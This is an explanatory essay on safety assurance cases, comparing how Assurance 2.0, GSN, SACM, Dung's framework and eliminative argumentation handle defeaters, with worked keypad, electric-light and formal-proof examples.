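Answer set programming has two kinds of negation. "-p" holds only if the solver can prove that p is false, while "not p" holds whenever the solver fails to prove p. If the second line had "not" in place of the minus sign, a doubt that nobody had investigated would have no effect, because the solver could not prove it. With the minus sign, the solver can't establish the sideclaim until someone gives it grounds to conclude that the doubt is false, so the burden of proof falls on the people defending the safety case. A claim p is "unsupported" when the solver can prove neither p nor "-p".

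Rushby proposed a simpler version of this idea in 2013. He attached a switch to each premise, so that "birds can fly" became "absent a defeater about flying, birds can fly". All the switches start off. A reviewer can turn one on to see which conclusions fail, or can start from an unwelcome result, such as a bird that can't fly, and use the solver to find which defeaters would explain it. This is useful for exploring a case even if the reviewer doesn't believe the defeater is true.

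*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Clarissa tools analyse the translated case. The user runs s(CASP) to try to prove the top claim. If the proof succeeds, s(CASP) displays the chain of reasoning. If it fails, the user can run the negated query, and s(CASP) returns the unresolved defeaters as violations.

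The solver can also check for contradictions and omissions, but someone must first label each claim with an object, a property and an environment. For "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software of ArduCopter, an open-source drone, and the property is "fit for purpose". Someone must also write rules about the labels, for example that nothing can be both safe and hazardous. In the ArduCopter case, one rule required evidence that every assessment was complete, and the solver traced a failure to the security assessment. The reliability of these checks depends on the labels and rules. Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate safety cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but they don't say how many real problems the checks found.

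In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues stated that ASCE did not yet support refutational reasoning, so it could not work out that a claim or defeater was false. It could have handled the "doubt raised" column in the keypad table, but not the "doubt refuted" column. A user would presumably have had to manually mark the defeater as addressed. In August 2024, Murugesan and colleagues described the translation to s(CASP), in which the exported rules included negated defeaters, but they did not say whether ASCE's own validity check had gained refutational reasoning.

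### Challenges in GSN and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

Goal Structuring Notation has its own way to record defeaters, called the dialectic extension. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation, added it in *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). In a set of slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), the group connects the extension to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

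A challenge in GSN is a dashed arrow from a claim or a piece of evidence to any symbol in the diagram or any line between symbols. A large cross marks a symbol or line as defeated. Assurance 2.0 doesn't need challenges to lines, because each argument step has its own node that a defeater can point to.

Where several subclaims support one claim in GSN, the lines between them represent a single inference, so a reviewer cannot challenge just one line. The reviewer has to challenge the strategy note instead, and add one if it is missing. The keypad diagram already has the strategy "argue over the possible sources of such errors", so the doubt "other design errors exist" would go there. The working group warns that people can easily challenge the wrong element, for example by challenging valid evidence when the problem is the inference drawn from it.

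The standard also uses "rebut" and "undercut" in its own way. A challenge rebuts if it is a claim and undercuts if it is evidence, whatever its target. The working group acknowledges that another part of the standard uses the terms differently and says it will fix this in the next version.

GSN is less strict than Assurance 2.0 about doubts that nobody has investigated. In the standard's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the target recovers if a counter-challenge succeeds. But the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group presents this as just one possible process. Another team could treat a challenge as only a question that takes further steps to settle.

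The working group's approach and the Assurance 2.0 rules differ most in how they treat the claims above a defeated part. The working group calls this "a matter for expert judgement" and expects that most teams will restructure the argument at that point. In one of its examples, a claim rests on three others, which might concern the product, the process that made it and its record in the field. Counter-evidence defeats one of the three, and the experts decide that the claim above is still valid but has weaker support. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, the same claim would be unsupported until the team removed the defeated claim and justified the inference again from the remaining two.

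In practice, somebody marks defeats by hand. *Dialectic Extension*, a page from the manual of a text-based GSN tool, shows an author typing "defeated: true" under a claim.

The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, also provides a standard way to represent counter-arguments as data. It defines the building blocks that a tool can use to store a safety case. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that develops software standards, released the latest formal version, 2.3, in October 2023 and a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026.

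In SACM 2.3, each link between parts of an argument has a setting called "isCounter", which is normally false. Setting it to true turns supporting evidence into counter-evidence. Each claim also has a declared status, which can be "defeated". In an example from OMG, evidence E3 has a counter-evidence link to claim G9, and G9 has the status "defeated". OMG also treats each link as an assertion, because someone could be wrong that one claim supports another. A link can therefore be defeated too, as in GSN. SACM gives tools a common way to store these facts, but recording that a claim is defeated doesn't settle what should happen to the claims above it.

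### Dung's framework and the return of a defeated argument

Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied a more general version of this problem. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed an abstract framework consisting only of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others, regardless of what the arguments are about. The task is to find out which arguments a reasonable person could accept.

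The most cautious method starts by accepting every argument that has no attackers, then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Suppose argument C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the method accepts C and rejects B. A then has no attackers left, so the method accepts it too. Researchers say that C has reinstated A. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either of them, both remain undecided, like Pollock's two people who disagree about the rain.

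GSN's counter-challenges work in much the same way, since defeating a challenge restores its target. Under Assurance 2.0's rules for ordinary defeaters, defeating a challenge does not restore its target. In the keypad case, "the reviewer has no example of another design error" corresponds to C. It would eliminate the reviewer's doubt and reinstate the sideclaim in Dung's framework, but in Assurance 2.0 it leaves both unsupported.

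The two approaches answer different questions. In Dung's framework, an argument needs no evidence and is acceptable unless something successfully attacks it. This makes sense in a debate, where each side is responsible for finding the weaknesses in the other's position. It would be dangerous as the only test for a safety case, because a claim with no evidence and no critics would pass. (Prakken's framework, which applies Dung's method to structured arguments, is a closer match.)

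Bloomfield and colleagues considered using this kind of logic and decided against it. They point out that it is designed to draw conclusions from contradictory premises, whereas they want to know which parts of a case people still dispute. Rushby made a similar argument in 2013. If one engineer says that Tweety can fly and another says that he can't, a logic can be used to choose between the two claims, but Rushby thinks that engineers working on a safety case should find out who is right and then correct the argument.

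### Should a tool or a person decide how far a doubt spreads?

Automatic rules are useful because tracing a doubt upwards through hundreds of claims is tedious, and computers do it more consistently than people. Rushby says real safety cases typically run to thousands of pages. He also cites a study by Greenwell and colleagues, who found logical fallacies in all three of the industrial safety cases they examined. Two reviewers read each case, and the flaws they found differed considerably.

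Automatic rules also make it harder to overlook an unresolved problem. If each of the Nimrod's open hazards had been recorded as an active defeater in a tool like ASCE, the top claim would have been visibly unsupported at the handover meetings in 2004. When experts decide instead how far a doubt spreads, some of them may badly want the case to be finished.

However, under an automatic rule, a trivial doubt, a fatal flaw and a remark as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" all have the same effect on the top claim. This could discourage people from recording small doubts, or encourage them to accept doubts too quickly to clear the diagram. In *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, a defeater lowers confidence in the claim it challenges by an amount that depends on how credible the defeater is. The software checks the author's formulas against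 12 rules for how defeaters should behave. This approach distinguishes large doubts from small ones, but somebody has to choose the formulas and decide how credible each defeater is.

For the most capable AI systems, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) keeps the strict rule that the top claim has no support until the team has dismissed or accepted every potential defeater. Because new threats can appear after a system is in use and a team can't investigate them all at once, the paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to tackle first. Defeaters that are ranked lower still count in full against the top claim.

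Doubts could arguably spread downwards too. If somebody challenges the definition of "safe" near the top of a case, everything below it might be an argument for the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that no calculation can determine which parts of a case need to change. They let doubts spread only upwards because they want the tool to show whether the argument is complete and, if not, where to look.

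That modest aim seems to me the right one for automatic rules, though it leaves a lot to human judgement.

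## Eliminative argumentation step by step

In Assurance 2.0, engineers build a positive argument and then attach defeaters to test it. In eliminative argumentation, which came out of the SEI's work, the argument consists mainly of defeaters and the answers to them. Evidence supports a claim only by removing doubts about it, so Goodenough defines confidence as the "absence of doubt".

### What a passed test rules out

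In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues explain the idea with a program made of four basic blocks, which are stretches of code with one entrance and one exit. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time it reaches the faulty statement. A single test executes blocks 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds.

The claim could be false in four ways, because any of the four blocks might contain an egregious error. The test rules out three of them and provides no information about block 3. Running the same test a hundred more times wouldn't rule out anything else, so one test of the program's other path would be more useful. Goodenough and colleagues call a test that eliminates no defeater irrelevant, since it can't increase confidence in any claim.

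The 2013 paper by Goodenough and colleagues puts this more strongly, calling a successful test result "by itself, meaningless". The claim is less extreme than it sounds, because most engineers who design a test already have in mind some fault that it should expose. The method requires them to write that fault down so that a reviewer can check whether the test could have exposed it.

Repeated tests help with faults that appear only occasionally, but even then they count in this method only by removing a stated doubt. In another example from the 2012 report, a claim about how often a system fails has the defeater "More than one failure has been observed in 15,000 tests". Once 15,000 tests have succeeded, the defeater is gone, and according to Goodenough and colleagues another 15,000 successes would add no confidence. 30,000 clean tests are better evidence than 15,000 because they can support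 a stronger claim, with roughly half the failure rate, but the extra tests count only once someone makes that claim.

### From Bacon to the SEI reports

The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who argued in *Novum Organum* (1620) that a long list of confirming examples gives weak support to a general conclusion, because a single contrary example can overturn it. He thought investigators should proceed by ruling things out. In books published between 1970 and 1989, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed this into a theory of eliminative induction, in which support for a hypothesis grows as investigators rule out more of the possible reasons for doubting it. Cohen called the resulting count a Baconian probability, though it isn't a probability in the usual sense.

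Goodenough and colleagues combined Cohen's theory of eliminative induction with the kinds of defeater described by Pollock and Prakken. The theory explains why removing a doubt should increase confidence, and the kinds of defeater help engineers find doubts to remove. The 2012 report also distinguishes justification for a claim, which is the ordinary argument and its evidence, from justification for believing the claim, which comes from identifying and eliminating defeaters.

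The report's separate confidence argument supplied the second kind, stating each defeater in reverse, as a claim to prove. For example, "There is an egregious error in block 3" became "at least one execution of block 3 is successful". In 2013, Goodenough and colleagues introduced the confidence map, a diagram that shows the defeaters themselves together with the claims, inference rules and evidence. *Eliminative Argumentation*, a 2015 SEI report by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, set out the full method.

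### The elements and how to word them

The method has fairly strict rules of wording. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, collected these rules from the documentation so that they could test how well a language model knew them. Claims and context notes work much as they do in GSN. The other main elements are as follows:

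- **Evidence:** a noun phrase followed by "showing" and an interpretation of the data, such as "logs showing no observed user errors".
- **Inference rule:** a statement of the form "if P, then Q".
- **Defeater:** a statement that begins with "Unless" if it attacks a claim or an inference rule, and with "But" if it attacks evidence.
- **Terminator:** a mark that ends a branch of the argument.

The wording rule for evidence is useful because it gives reviewers something to dispute. Nobody can disagree with "User trial logs", which is only the name of a document, but a reviewer can dispute "Logs showing no observed user errors" because it includes what the author thinks the document shows.

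Eliminative argumentation has two terminators. "Assumed OK" means that the author assumes a defeater is false and considers the reason too obvious to need more argument or evidence. "Is OK" applies to an inference rule that is a tautology, meaning its conclusion only restates its premise. Such a rule can't have an undercutting defeater, because its conclusion can't be false when its premise is true.

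In the four-block example, the rule "if every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an egregious error" is of this kind, because it follows from the definition of an egregious error. The next rule up, "if no block contains an egregious error, the program contains none", does need defending, because the analyst who divided the program into blocks may have missed a block. A reader could easily take both rules for plain logic, so it is worth writing them out and checking each one.

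In an inference rule from P to Q, either P or Q must be an eliminated defeater, but not both. In practice, this produces two rules for each stage of the argument. One leads from the evidence to the elimination of a defeater, and the other leads from the eliminated defeaters to the claim. The 2013 keypad example is a little simpler, because a single rule for each piece of evidence leads straight to the claim.

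### Working through the keypad example

The example begins one level higher, with the claim "entry errors caused by keypad design are mitigated". Goodenough and colleagues ask what would make someone doubt this claim, and turn the three design errors from the GSN diagram into rebutting defeaters. Each doubt determines what the rest of the case has to show. The argument includes "Keypad markings are unambiguous" because that would remove the concern that different users might interpret the markings differently.

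Goodenough and colleagues recommend identifying the defeaters before deciding how to develop the argument further. This order matters, because an author who starts from the available evidence will tend to think of doubts that the evidence can answer. For the claim about markings, the procedure goes like this:

1. State the claim: "keypad markings are unambiguous".
2. List the rebutting defeaters. Experts who analysed the design might find ambiguities, and users might make errors because they misread the markings.
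3. Choose evidence or a subclaim that would show each defeater to be false. For the first one, the team has the results of a design review that found no ambiguities.
4. Write out the inference rule that connects this evidence to the claim: "If results of a review reveal no ambiguities, keypad markings are unambiguous."
5. List the undercutting defeaters of the rule. A deficient review could miss ambiguities that are really there.
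6. List the undermining defeaters of the evidence. The reviewers may have examined a design that is no longer current.
7. Repeat the process for the new defeaters. To answer the worry about a deficient review, the team claims that the reviewers followed accepted practices for reviewing how people interact with a device.
8. Stop when no further doubt seems credible, and mark the end of the branch.

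The user logs go through the same steps. They answer the second rebutting defeater, and the inference rule is that if nobody observed any user errors, the markings are unambiguous. The evidence has one defeater and the rule has three. The full confidence map contains the following, with the wording slightly simplified:

- **Claim:** keypad markings are unambiguous.
  - **Rebutting defeater:** unless analysis of the keypad design reveals ambiguities.
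    - **Evidence:** results of a design review showing no ambiguities.
      - **Undermining defeater:** but the reviewed design is not the current design. (Eliminated)
    - **Inference rule:** if a review reveals no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous.
      - **Undercutting defeater:** unless the review process was deficient. (Eliminated)
        - **Claim:** the review process followed accepted practices.
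  - **Rebutting defeater:** unless users made errors because of ambiguous markings.
    - **Evidence:** logs showing no observed user errors.
      - **Undermining defeater:** but the logs are inaccurate. (Eliminated)
    - **Inference rule:** if nobody observed user errors, the markings are unambiguous.
      - **Undercutting defeater:** unless there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. (Eliminated)
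      - **Undercutting defeater:** unless the users were atypical. (Open)
      - **Undercutting defeater:** unless the usage conditions were atypical. (Open)

Six of the map's eight defeaters are at its leaves, the ends of the branches. The other two, the rebutting defeaters, are higher up, and more specific doubts replace them. For example, whether a design analysis would reveal ambiguities now depends on whether the review examined the current keypad and was done properly. Goodenough and colleagues call this doubt refinement. They treat four of the six leaf defeaters as eliminated and write the result as 4|6.

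### What the positive argument left out

The original GSN diagram covered this part of the case with three symbols, one for the claim and one for each of the two pieces of evidence. The confidence map has the same claim and evidence but uses 14 symbols. Most of the additional symbols represent assumptions that were implicit in the GSN diagram.

In the GSN diagram, the review and the logs sit side by side under the claim, so the logs look like optional extra support. The map shows that they address different doubts. Experts can notice that two symbols look alike even if no trial user has confused them yet. Users can also misread a symbol that every expert thought was clear, so the review couldn't replace the logs if the team lost them.

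The map also shows which further work would be useful. If all the trial users were young engineers in a well-lit office, a clean log would be weak evidence about a tired nurse on a night shift or a patient with poor eyesight. A team that had only the GSN diagram and wanted stronger evidence might run more trials with the same engineers in the same office. This would address the number of trials, which is already marked as settled on the map, but would not resolve either open doubt. The team needs trials with different people in more realistic conditions.

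A careful author could have put all of this into a positive argument by adding subclaims such as "the trial users were typical". GSN permits that, but eliminative argumentation requires the author to look for ways each inference could fail. This routine search is probably the method's main advantage, more than its new symbols.

The map is still only as good as the judgements in it. Of the four eliminated defeaters, only the one about a deficient review has anything beneath it, and that is a claim without evidence. Goodenough and colleagues mark the other three as eliminated without further argument. This is reasonable in an invented example, but a real team shouldn't dismiss "the reviewed design is not the current design" so easily, because a version record could settle it. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues suggest checking the configuration management, the system for tracking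 versions, to deal with the same doubt about test results. A terminator placed too early can bring back the confirmation bias that the method is supposed to reduce, though the reviewer can see where the author decided to stop and can challenge that decision.

The argument has to stop somewhere, because it is always possible to think of another doubt. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that most people find this disturbing when they first meet the method. They reply that ordinary safety cases are in the same position, since new information can always force a revision, and that the map only makes the decision to stop explicit.

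The keypad map also has a gap. At the higher level, Goodenough and colleagues include the defeater that the team has not identified every relevant design error. The claim about markings has no equivalent defeater, because each inference rule leads directly from one piece of evidence to the claim. There is no rule that the markings are unambiguous if both rebutting defeaters are false, so there is nowhere to attach the possibility of a third rebutting defeater. The later form of the notation has a separate rule from eliminated defeaters to the claim, where this possibility can be attached.

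### How the notation has changed in use

Practitioners have since relaxed the method in several ways. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) describes doubts as "resolved" rather than "eliminated", because it is often impossible to eliminate a doubt completely. It counts a doubt as resolved once it is too small to threaten the case.

They also use a wider set of marks. "OK" means that the author accepts something without further doubt, "residual" marks an accepted doubt, as in Assurance 2.0, and "unavailable" means that the evidence doesn't exist yet. They illustrate the first two with an argument that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One defeater is that the temperature might not drop low enough, and the evidence against it gets an "OK". Another is that there might not be enough moisture. The evidence against that is a storm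 over the Pacific, but the wind might change or the storm might never reach the city. There is evidence against both possibilities, but each piece has an unresolved defeater of its own, so they mark those two defeaters as residual.

These marks make a distinction that the 2013 map did not. Its two open defeaters about atypical users and conditions could be work the team still plans to do or doubts it has decided to accept, and a regulator would want to know which. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) gives unfinished branches a separate mark, "undeveloped", and treats an argument as invalid if any line of reasoning ends without a mark.

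Diemert and colleagues also let one claim support another directly, which the original method did not allow, because splitting a complicated claim into simpler ones is useful. They add strategy notes like those in GSN, which the original notation didn't have. Diemert treats an inference rule as always present but lets the author leave it unwritten when the inference seems obvious.

These changes make the diagrams shorter and easier to write, but also more like the positive arguments the method was meant to improve on. Leaving inference rules unwritten is probably the bigger risk. In the original keypad diagram, the inference from clean logs to clear markings must have seemed obvious too, but it turned out to have three defeaters.

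### Where a formal proof fits

Software engineers generally regard a formal proof as stronger evidence than tests, and Diemert and colleagues use this view in an example about a sorting routine. The defeater is that the routine has a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give only moderate confidence that it doesn't, because neither can show that the routine is free of defects. A proof would increase confidence further, but it is marked "unavailable".

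In *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, Goodenough and Weinstock (2015) explain which doubts remain even when a proof contains no mistakes. A proof about a real system is always a proof about a model of that system. The claim is that system S has property P, and the rebutting defeater is that a counterexample exists. The evidence is a proof that model M has property Q, which restates P in the model's terms. To connect the proof to the real system, the argument needs a rule that Goodenough and Weinstock label an "inference to reality": if Q holds in the model, then no counterexample exists in the system.

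This argument has three defeaters at the next level down:

- The proof has a bug, which undermines the evidence.
- The model is not credible, which undercuts the inference.
- P and Q are not equivalent, which also undercuts the inference.

A perfect proof removes only the first defeater. The second needs further refinement, because a model can be wrong in several ways. Its structure or assumed environment may not match the system, or its parameters may be wrong. If the analyst can't prove even trivial properties of the model, that also suggests it was built incorrectly.

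Goodenough and Weinstock demonstrate this with a physical triangle whose sides of length 3 and 4 meet at a right angle. Pythagoras' theorem gives exactly 5 for the third side, but it applies to an ideal triangle. The physical one may not lie in a plane, and its sides and angle may differ slightly from those in the model. The claim that the third side is equal to 5 therefore has a context note defining "equal to 5" as within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence.

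They then suppose that each side is accurate to within 0.02 and the angle to within 1 degree, all with 99% confidence. To find the effect on the third side C, they use the general formula for a triangle with sides A and B and angle γ between them:

C = √(A² + B² − 2AB cos γ)

C is therefore within 0.05 of 5 with 99% confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66% confidence. The claim falls short of its stated confidence even though the proof has no flaws.

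An error of 0.02 in one of the sides changes C by 0.012 or 0.016, while an error of 1 degree in the angle changes it by about 0.042. The angle is therefore the main problem, and the team should measure it more precisely. Even a perfect angle would only just be enough, though, because the two sides alone use up the whole tolerance of 0.02 if the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution. The team could also measure the sides more precisely, or weaken the claim to a tolerance of 0.05.

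Few real systems allow such a neat calculation. Goodenough and Weinstock's more realistic example is an engine that an unauthenticated user must not be able to start. The evidence is a proof about a state machine, which models a system as a set of possible states and the transitions between them. The proof shows that an unauthenticated user can never reach the state "start engine". The doubts follow the same pattern. The proof might have a bug, the model might not be credible, or the theorem might not correctly express what the designers mean by authentication.

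Goodenough and Weinstock offer several claims to support the model's credibility. One is that every state in the model can be reached. If no user could reach "start engine", the theorem would be true whether or not authentication worked. Another is that a tool derived the model from the actual code, which makes it less likely that the model and the design differ.

They also mention that the current model is a revision of earlier ones in which the property could not be proven. This shows that the proof can fail, so its success is some evidence for the property. The earlier failures are reassuring if the engineers found a real flaw and corrected the design, but they are a reason to doubt the model if the engineers only adjusted it until the proof went through. A reviewer would need to see what changed between versions to tell which happened. None of these claims has much bearing on another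 doubt that Goodenough and Weinstock list, that the model's transition conditions and frequencies might not match how the engine really operates. Someone has to observe the engine to remove that doubt.

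## Does removing every listed doubt establish the claim?

Suppose a team has followed the eliminative method to the end and has good evidence against every defeater on its list. To conclude that the system is safe, the team has to argue roughly as follows:

1. If the system is unsafe, at least one of the listed defeaters is true.
2. Every listed defeater is false.
3. Therefore the system is not unsafe.
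4. Therefore the system is safe.

Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3. Nearly all the work in a confidence map goes into line 2. Design reviews, user logs and proofs are used to show that a listed defeater is false, and the undercutting and undermining defeaters are possible reasons they fail to show it.

The argument depends mostly on line 1, the completeness premise. Evidence against the listed defeaters can't support this premise, because it concerns what is missing from the list. A team could prove that nobody presses two keys at once, that nobody misreads the markings and that the keys never bounce, and the keypad could still miss key presses for a reason not on the list.

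A team can make the completeness premise trivially true by adding a catch-all defeater, "the system is unsafe for some other reason". But to establish line 2, it then has to refute the catch-all, and it can only do that by showing that the rest of the list is complete, which is no easier than before.

Listing more defeaters does help, because the completeness premise requires only that at least one of them be true of any unsafe system. A listed defeater need not make the system unsafe by itself, so an engineer who isn't sure whether a fault matters can include it, but must then refute it.

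### From "not unsafe" to "safe"

The step from line 3 to line 4 cancels two negatives. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that classical logic allows this but intuitionistic logic doesn't, because it doesn't assume every statement is either true or false. Few engineers need to worry about this, since a device either meets a stated limit on risk or doesn't.

Ordinary language causes more trouble, because refuting "unsafe" establishes "safe" only if "unsafe" covers everything that "safe" excludes. Suppose the claim is that an insulin pump's risk of injury is acceptably low, and the team takes "unsafe" to mean that the pump is likely to kill someone. A pump that often causes minor injuries is neither safe nor unsafe in these senses, so showing that a pump is not "unsafe" would not establish the claim.

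### An electric light that might be faulty

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate eliminative argumentation with an electric light that an electrician has just installed. The claim is that the light is OK, and its exact defeater is "the light is faulty". The light could be faulty because of the bulb, the switch, or the wiring, and the team tries to refute all three possibilities.

Most defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are what Bloomfield and colleagues call exploratory, meaning that they comment on an argument that already exists. An exact defeater is a step in the argument itself, and the claim it points to has no other support. (If the claim already has a subcase, ASCE ignores it while the exact defeater is in place.) The value of the claim is the opposite of the defeater's value:

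- If the exact defeater is false, the claim is true.
- If the exact defeater is true, the claim is false.
- If the exact defeater is unsupported, the claim is unsupported.

The author decides whether to mark a defeater as exact, and can be wrong. In a longer version of the example, the exact defeater "bulb has long life" points to the statement "bulb is OK now but wears out". Bloomfield and colleagues say the author should explain why one negates the other, possibly after refining the wording. These two need refining, because both are false if the bulb is already dead.

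### Why faults combine by "or"

A positive argument that the light is OK must show that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK, so these subclaims combine by "and". In the negative argument, one fault is enough to make the light faulty, so the faults combine by "or". The change follows from De Morgan's law, by which "not all of these are OK" means the same as "at least one of these is not OK". Bloomfield and colleagues call the "or" version a disjunctive decomposition. ASCE has a separate block for it, so that the author has to choose it deliberately and reviewers can see the choice.

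"Or" is rarely the right way to join subclaims in a positive argument, even when it looks right. Suppose a system has two redundant subsystems, A and B, and is safe as long as either one works. If the author could write "A works or B works" and then support only the half about A, the case would not cover what happens when A fails and B has to take over. Bloomfield and colleagues instead ask for three subclaims joined by "and", which cover the situations where both subsystems work, only A works and only B works. They include the first because the two subsystems might interfere with each other. The author also has to rule out the situation where neither works, so even this short positive argument depends on a complete list of situations.

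The one exception they know of is a template that many projects will reuse. A template for lights might include the rule that a bulb will last long enough if it is an LED or is labeled for 10,000 hours. Each installation then uses whichever condition applies.

### The missing rule for "false"

Under the May 2024 report's rule for "or", the upper claim is true if the sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true, and unsupported otherwise, so it can never be false. This creates a problem for the electric light example, as the table shows. The middle columns apply the published rules, and the last column adds the premise that only these three faults are possible.

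| The three fault claims | "The light is faulty" | "The light is OK" | "The light is OK", with the premise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is true | true | false | false |
| None is true, but at least one is unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| All three are false | unsupported | unsupported | true |

In the bottom row, the team has refuted every fault, which is all the method requires, but "the light is faulty" is still only unsupported. The exact defeater passes that value on to the claim, so under the published rules this eliminative argument does not establish it.

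The rule's caution is justified because the "or" step means only that if the bulb, switch or wiring is faulty, then the light is faulty. Inferring that the light isn't faulty because none of these three is faulty would be denying the antecedent. A tripped circuit breaker could still leave the room dark.

To reach "false", the argument needs a premise that runs the other way: if the light is faulty, then the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty. This is the completeness premise again. In the notation of the logic program, where a minus sign means "it is false that", the missing rule would look like this:

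```
-light_faulty :- -bulb_faulty, -switch_faulty, -wiring_faulty, only_these_faults.
```

Without the last term, an author could list only a faulty bulb as a doubt, refute it and conclude that the claim about the whole light is true.

Bloomfield and colleagues come close to this in a footnote. They warn that turning a positive argument into its negative counterpart is a fallacy in general, but is valid if the original "if" can be strengthened to "if and only if". Any one fault then proves that the light is faulty, and the absence of all three proves that it isn't. A successful eliminative argument needs only the second inference, and the first matters when a fault turns out to be real.

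The tool does not pass "false" upwards, and they also suggest working around this with another exact defeater. In this example, the author could attach "the light is not faulty" to "the light is faulty" and support it with the claims that the bulb, switch and wiring are all OK, plus a sideclaim that nothing else can go wrong. The top claim would then be true, but the support at the bottom is the ordinary positive argument, and the two negations above it cancel out.

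No later version of the report seems to supply the missing rule. Bloomfield and colleagues' web page for the report lists only the May 2024 text, and in August 2024 Murugesan and colleagues referred readers to other work by the Assurance 2.0 team for details of eliminative argumentation. It is unclear whether the software has since gained such a rule. Adding one would be a small change to the tool, but the people writing the case would still have to justify the sideclaim.

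### A list that was complete until somebody asked about next month

The longer version of the light example starts with a positive argument that relies on the bulb, switch and wiring being OK, and on a sideclaim that these are the only cases to consider. A reviewer then attaches an exploratory defeater to the sideclaim because a light that works today may soon fail. Three possibilities appear beneath this defeater, joined by "or": the bulb, the switch or the wiring is OK now but will not last.

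The team refutes the possibility about the bulb with evidence that it is an LED. Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so those two possibilities are unsupported. The defeater is therefore unsupported, and so are the sideclaim and the top claim.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that future failure is a valid concern and that the team should revise the case. The new version would define "OK" as working now and for a specified time under a specified pattern of use, and have separate branches for the present and the future. They add that in practice nobody would build such an elaborate subcase, and the team would instead accept that the light could fail in the near future and start revising.

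The original list covered every part of the light, but it was adequate only for a claim about today, not for one about the coming year. Whether the list is complete therefore depends on what the top claim means, and a team that changes a definition in a context note may need to look for defeaters again, even if the system hasn't changed.

### Nobody can list every doubt

One objection to eliminative argumentation is that the completeness premise is never certain. Goodenough and colleagues concede this in their 2012 report and aim to identify as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable, because a system's environment may change or people may use the system in ways nobody imagined.

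They also conclude only that, if all the identified defeaters are false, we have no reasons to doubt the claim. This doesn't require the completeness premise, because it describes what the team knows. But a regulator deciding whether patients may use a pump needs a conclusion about the pump itself, and reaching that conclusion requires the completeness premise.

The objection is stronger for some systems than for others. In the four-block program from the same report, a tool could check that every statement belongs to one of the blocks, so the claim that all the blocks have been found can be very well supported. No comparable check exists for a list of the ways a tired nurse might misuse a keypad.

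The usual reply is that a positive argument needs the same completeness, as the electric light example shows. The positive step is "if the bulb, switch and wiring are OK, then the light is OK". The completeness premise is "if the light is faulty, then the bulb, switch or wiring is faulty". These are contrapositives, so they are logically equivalent, and an author who writes only about parts that work still relies on the completeness premise.

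Advocates of positive arguments accept the burden. Rushby says in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017) that assurance must establish that the hazard analysis was complete and effective. He distinguishes cases with too little evidence for a claim from cases that omit a necessary claim. More testing of the bulb can strengthen the evidence about it but doesn't reveal that the case omitted the circuit breaker. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which also builds positive cases, lists untreated hazards among its possible defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can declare a hazard analysis perfect.

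So the objection is sound, but it doesn't favour either form of argument. It shows that a finished case doesn't prove the system is safe.

### Where the gap appears and who has to fill it

If both forms need the same premise, the choice between them depends on practical differences. One difference is where a reader can see that the list might be incomplete. For the keypad, the GSN diagram has only a context note, Assurance 2.0 would have a sideclaim, and the confidence map by Goodenough and colleagues has an undercutting defeater. In their 2012 report, they say there is always at least one undercutting defeater wherever a rule combines subclaims into a higher claim.

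Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation also differ in who has to raise doubts about an inference. In Assurance 2.0, an author who writes a sideclaim has to support it, but if the author leaves it out, a reviewer has to notice and object. In eliminative argumentation, authors have to raise the doubt against their own inference rule, and it stays open until somebody answers it. Later versions of the method let authors leave the rule unwritten, in which case they no longer have to raise that doubt.

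Both methods also let an author make the diagram look finished without arguing for the completeness premise, by marking the sideclaim as an assumption or the defeater as "assumed OK". Reviewers should probably check these places first, since a few words there may be all that supports the premise.

The wording also affects what people look for. A reviewer given the statement "these are the only design errors to consider" has a list to approve, while a reviewer given "other design errors exist" has an example to find. These tasks feel different, even though evidence for one statement is evidence against the other. A single missed key press is enough to prove that other errors exist, whereas a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the list can easily believe the job is done.

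This seems to be the best argument for starting from doubt, but it is about psychology. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports that eliminative argumentation has worked on real systems and mention that some people find it more persuasive, but success on a real system doesn't show that a positive case would have missed anything. Better evidence would come from giving the same system to two groups of reviewers.

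### Starting from the claim or from the doubt

Assurance 2.0 favours making a positive argument and then testing it with defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case should explain why a system is safe, and that the reasons must have been part of its design, because a case cannot create them. Evaluators need to understand those reasons without repeating the developers' work. A list of refuted faults may give them good grounds to believe that a light works without explaining how it works.

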